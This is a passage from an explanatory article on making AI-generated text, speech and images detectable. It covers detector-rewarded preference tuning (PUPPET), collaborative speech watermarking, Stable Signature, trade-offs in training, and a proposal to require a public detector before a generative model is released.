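The gains were also largely specific to the detector used in training. The AUROC of another detector, MAGE, on essays fell slightly after tuning with OpenAI's detector, from 89.4% to 87.7%, but rose to 94.2% when Saito and colleagues trained with MAGE instead. They consider this specificity part of the design, because they want a company to be able to trace its own model's output, much as it would with a secret watermark key. With PUPPET, the OpenAI detector's AUROC for telling Llama's essays from those of an untuned Qwen3 model rose from 78% to 99%. This advantage would probably shrink if Qwen's developer trained with the same detector.

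PUPPET may resist rewording less well than its test results suggest. Saito and colleagues ran the texts through Dipper, a paraphrasing program. AUROC fell by as much as 49 points for the watermarks, but by an average of 1.2 for PUPPET. But Dipper is a language model, and its rewording made the untuned model's essays easier to detect, raising their AUROC from 87.0% to 92.9%. The AUROC for PUPPET's essays fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. Much of what the detector found after paraphrasing may have come from Dipper, and a person rewriting the essay by hand might leave less for the detector to find.

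Training on the quality score alone did not reliably improve detection, and training on the detector alone made the writing worse. PUPPET's combined reward improved both, but quality training alone raised the essay grade by about 0.8, roughly twice as much as PUPPET did. The judge that graded the essays also supplied the training reward, so neither gain in grade is independent evidence of better writing.

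An earlier method trains the detector along with the model. Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between training the detector to separate the model's text from human writing and training the model to raise the detector's score. A detector trained on a small untuned model's news articles had an AUROC of 98.2%, and tuning the model as well raised it to 99.9%. With the threshold set to catch 99% of generated text, the share of human articles wrongly flagged fell from 34.6% to 0.9%.

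### Helping a detector while fooling another

Researchers have trained speech generators with rewards for both realism and detectability in the same run. In *Collaborative Watermarking for Adversarial Speech Synthesis*, Juvela and Wang (2023) trained a vocoder, the component that produces the waveform, together with two kinds of network trained to distinguish real speech from generated speech. The vocoder learned to fool one kind, the discriminator, which encouraged realistic sound. It also learned to make detection easier for the other, the collaborator, by adding a signal that listeners would not notice.

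For comparison, they trained the same detectors to recognize the vocoder's speech without influencing it. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%. On clean recordings, collaboration cut one detector's rate from 3.5% to 1.6% and another's from 0.34% to 0.12%. Listeners rated the naturalness of the collaborating vocoders between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5, which was not statistically significantly different from the ordinary vocoder's 3.5.

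A vocoder being trained to sound real can therefore also become easier to detect, without sounding noticeably worse. But the signal was fragile. When the training had not included altered speech, slightly speeding up or slowing down the test recordings raised one collaborating detector's error rate to 43%, compared with 18% for its passive counterpart.

A frozen detector also did much worse than one trained jointly with the vocoder. Two ready-made detectors performed close to chance on the vocoder's speech. Training the vocoder to make its speech easier for them to detect lowered their error rates to 18% and 11%, still several times higher than those of jointly trained detectors. PUPPET uses a frozen detector, so a speech version of it might have the same weakness.

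Compression is a bigger practical problem, because nearly all online audio is compressed. Juvela and Wang (2024), in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis*, compressed the speech during training so that the vocoder had to learn a signal that survives compression. When they trained with two common formats at several levels of compression, the collaborating detector had an overall error rate of 6.4%, compared with 20.8% for a passive detector. Training only with the heaviest compression gave the most robust signal, with an error rate of 4.2%, but also the worst sound. Training at one moderate setting left the collaborating detector with more errors than the passive one.

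### Teaching an image decoder to leave a readable mark

Nobody appears to have published an image or video version of PUPPET, in which preference tuning rewards a generator for being detectable. Researchers have, however, used watermark readers as a training signal for image decoders. In Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues' *The Stable Signature* (2023), a frozen reader tries to recover a fixed 48-bit message from each picture. Training adjusts the decoder to minimize

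loss = error in the message + λ·visible change from the original decoder's picture

The weight λ sets how much picture quality counts. Training took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 pictures. With the threshold set so that only one unmarked picture in a billion would match by chance, the reader detected the mark in 99% of unedited marked pictures. The one-in-a-billion rate was calculated by treating the bits read from an unmarked picture as fair coin tosses.

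A later method shows that a stronger detection signal can reduce picture quality. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to copy marked pictures and varied the extra weight on making the mark readable. They measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Unmarked pictures scored 10.7.

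| Where the original mark was added | Weight on readability | Bits read correctly after edits (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 | 51.4 | 10.7 |
| Pixels | 0.1 | 89.2 | 11.4 |
| Pixels | 1.0 | 93.0 | 17.1 |
| Latent code | 0 | 94.4 | 11.3 |
| Latent code | 0.1 | 96.8 | 11.5 |

Without extra weight, the decoder learned nothing of the pixel mark and got only half the bits right, the same as guessing. Forcing it to learn the mark made the pictures much worse. The mark added to the latent code was far easier to learn and reduced quality only slightly. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the pixel mark relies on fine patterns that the decoder has trouble reproducing. The loss of quality from making images detectable therefore depends heavily on whether the generator can easily produce the signal.

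They also trained the mark into the denoising network instead of the decoder. The mark stayed readable when the original network did the early denoising steps and the marked network did only the last few. A company might therefore use a preference-tuned network for most of the steps and a marked one for the rest, though it would have to check that the two work well together.

### What preference tuning for detectable pictures would need

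The basic steps of PUPPET's method would be easy to apply to portraits. A generator would make five portraits for a prompt, a detector and a reward model would score them, and DPO would train on the best and worst. But choosing among finished pictures can only strengthen a signal that already varies between them. An unmarked picture matches about 24 of the 48 bits in a Stable Signature message by chance, and the best of five would match about 28, well short of the roughly 41 that Fernandez and colleagues' test needs. Their training works quickly because the decoder gets a correction for each pixel from the watermark reader, whereas a choice between two portraits provides only one comparison.

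If a decoder leaves a trace in every picture, all five portraits have it, so the trace cannot affect which one wins and does not need a reward. PUPPET's method would suit traces that appear in only some pictures, which are also the ones that ordinary preference tuning might remove.

In one version of the earlier example of flaws and traces, every flawed picture had the trace but only 60% of clean ones did. Training on visible realism cut flawed pictures to 5% and left the trace in 62% of all pictures. Adding a reward of λ for every picture with the trace multiplies the odds of the trace by e^λ when β = 1, so λ = 2.45 brings the share of pictures with the trace back to 95%. Because every flawed picture has the trace, the same reward also raises the share of flawed pictures from 5% to 7.7%. If the trace were unrelated to visible flaws, the reward would not change that share.

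If the reward came from a forensic detector that responds partly to gloss, the generator would learn to make visibly glossier pictures. A watermark reader is a better choice because the developer can design the watermark to be invisible. Either detector would need to score compressed and resized copies during training, or the generator might learn a signal that disappears when someone posts the picture. Making output detectable might also reduce quality less in pictures than in writing, because text has no equivalent of an invisible pixel pattern.

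A developer could also make detectability a constraint, training for quality as usual and adding the detector's score only when the detector catches fewer than, say, 95% of the generator's pictures. This would avoid giving up quality for detection that the developer doesn't need. Gesny and colleagues use a watermark reader to steer each picture as it forms, instead of training the generator. They run the reader on simulated edits of the picture, which helps the mark survive some edits that the reader could not originally handle.

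### Protecting traces without rewarding them

The simplest precaution is to keep detectors out of realism rewards, so that training doesn't directly reward the generator for removing hidden traces. Developers who do this give up some realism. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that training against detectors lowered the detectors' confidence and also made the voices sound more realistic, similar to RealGen's effect in images.

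Leaving detectors out of the reward may cause only a modest loss for images. In RealGen's tests, SRPO, which uses no detector, did almost as well against photographs as the detector reward did before prompt expansion. SRPO still raised the held-out detector's estimate that the images were real, though by less, so leaving detectors out reduces the risk of undetectable fakes but doesn't remove it. A developer who does this should also leave out reward models trained on pictures of known origin, such as PortraitGen's.

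Preference tuning normally leaves the decoder unchanged, and keeping it frozen preserves its trace and any mark built into it. Rebuffi and colleagues found that changes to the rest of the generator don't affect such a mark, while a mark in the denoising network can fade when someone fine-tunes the model with LoRA. However, freezing the decoder prevents the developer from using a better one to improve fine texture or small lettering. It also doesn't protect the trace or mark if a user swaps in a different decoder.

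A developer can limit how far tuning moves the generator from the original. The penalty β·KL does this, and it comes with a guarantee. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the share of generated pictures that a fixed detector catches can change by at most

√(KL/2)

KL must stay below 0.005 to guarantee that detection falls by no more than five percentage points. But that limit also applies to visible flaws, so if 45% of pictures were flawed before tuning, at least 40% would still be flawed afterwards. In the earlier example, cutting flaws from 45% to 5% takes a KL of about 0.41, which allows detection to fall by up to 45 points.

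Penalizing drift is therefore too imprecise a way to protect detection, because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Xu, Yao and Liu used such a penalty to keep their model's writing readable, but they didn't measure its separate effect on detection. By measuring the trace directly, a developer could allow large visible improvements while holding detection steady.

Changing what raters are asked might also help. A developer could ask whether a hand has the right number of fingers or whether a face is in focus, without asking whether the portrait could pass for a photograph. No experiment seems to have compared these instructions. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from RealGen's tests, where general preference rewards did not help pictures pass the held-out detector.

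Removing the question about realism from raters' instructions would have limited effects. Raters would still mark down waxy skin, so visible flaws would still become rarer. The main difference would probably be in style, because tuning would favour glossy images over the ordinary snapshots that some customers want.

Developers still need to test their generators even with these precautions, and the tests should include held-out detectors because PUPPET's gains were uneven across detectors. For each tuned release, a developer could test the existing detectors, a detector retrained on the new output and any watermark reader. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 photographs with no false alarms, and a company that trains image generators can run a test of that size.

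A held-out detector gradually becomes a less independent test as a developer reuses it. If a developer tries twenty versions of a generator and releases the one that scores best on the detector, the detector has influenced the result, even though no training run used it. An outside tester could keep some detectors private and report only whether the final version passes.

### A detector as a condition of release

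In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue that such a test should be compulsory. Under their proposal, an organization could not release a generative model to the public until it had demonstrated a reliable way to detect the model's output. It would then have to offer the detector free to everyone. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

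Knott and colleagues argue that a generator's developer should be responsible for making its output detectable. Readers need to know where something came from. A teacher judges an essay differently if a student did not write it, and a moderator wants to know whether hundreds of posts came from one machine. People who spread generated material can't be relied on to disclose it, and detectors that study only the finished text or picture will probably get worse as generators improve. The generator itself therefore has to support detection, which only its developer can arrange.

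The prediction about detectors is the weakest step, since retrained detectors have found traces in the output of many recent generators. But the conclusion does not depend on traces disappearing. Detectors often fail on generators they weren't trained on, and a developer can produce unlimited examples from a new model before anyone else has access to it, so the developer would be in the best position to build the first detector.

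Knott and colleagues would let developers choose the detection method. Besides watermarks and statistical detectors, they suggest that a company keep a private log of everything its model produces and check disputed items against it, as plagiarism software does. Preference tuning can't weaken a log, because it doesn't depend on any trace in the output. But the log covers only material made on the company's own servers, and storing every user's output creates a privacy problem.

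A hidden signal that software can detect would leave generated media just as realistic, so most legitimate users would lose little. Critics would have a strong objection to making generators visibly worse, because most people who want realistic media have no wish to deceive anyone. Film-makers, advertisers and people who have lost their voices all have good reasons to want it, and synthetic speech was good enough for widespread commercial use long ago, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). Juvela and Wang call deceptive realism "merely a side-product of a high-quality system".

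Deciding who can use the detector is a harder problem. A newspaper can't use a signal that only one company can read, so Knott and colleagues want the tool to be public. But a public tool lets a forger check each fake before posting it. If the detector catches 95% of pictures and its misses are independent, a forger who tries twenty versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. Someone with the detector's full code could train a generator to evade it. Limiting how often people can use the tool would slow forgers down, but it would also hinder honest users who need to check many pictures.

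The public also needs one place to check media, instead of a separate tool for each generator. The US think tank Brookings, in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, so companies would have to coordinate. Knott and colleagues propose a service that combines the detectors for the most popular generators, but this could also combine their false alarms. If twenty detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of photographs, independently, together they would wrongly flag 18%. Watermark readers with false-positive rates near one in a million would avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them to trained classifiers.

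Users might also move to models that are harder to detect. Saito and colleagues give this as a reason to protect quality, but they did not measure whether anyone switches. Their results suggest that some pressure to switch would remain, because a competitor who trained only for quality would have gained about twice as much on essays. A rule covering every developer would remove much of this disadvantage, but it would not deter people who specifically want to avoid detection, who have the strongest reason to switch.

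The most serious difficulty is that users can retrain models with open weights. PUPPET needed only an hour or two of training, and a user could probably undo its effect as quickly by retraining with the sign of the detector's score reversed. Knott and colleagues point out that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If those few complied, and their licences required modified versions to comply too, many ordinary users would end up with detectable models. Knott and colleagues accept that state-backed groups and other determined actors would ignore the rule.

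Modifying a model creates a problem even when companies want to comply. Knott and colleagues would place the duty on the original developer and expect its detector to keep working on products built from the model. That expectation is reasonable when a product only adds instructions to the prompt, but much less certain to hold when a company tunes the model on its own users' votes. The duty to test would therefore have to apply again after each round of such tuning.

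Knott and colleagues would require a detection tool that works against the evasion methods in use at the time, though they do not expect it to be perfect. Brookings similarly wants watermarks to be hard enough to evade that most generated content remains identifiable. It expects them to be useful mainly for the output of popular models and of limited use when the stakes are high.
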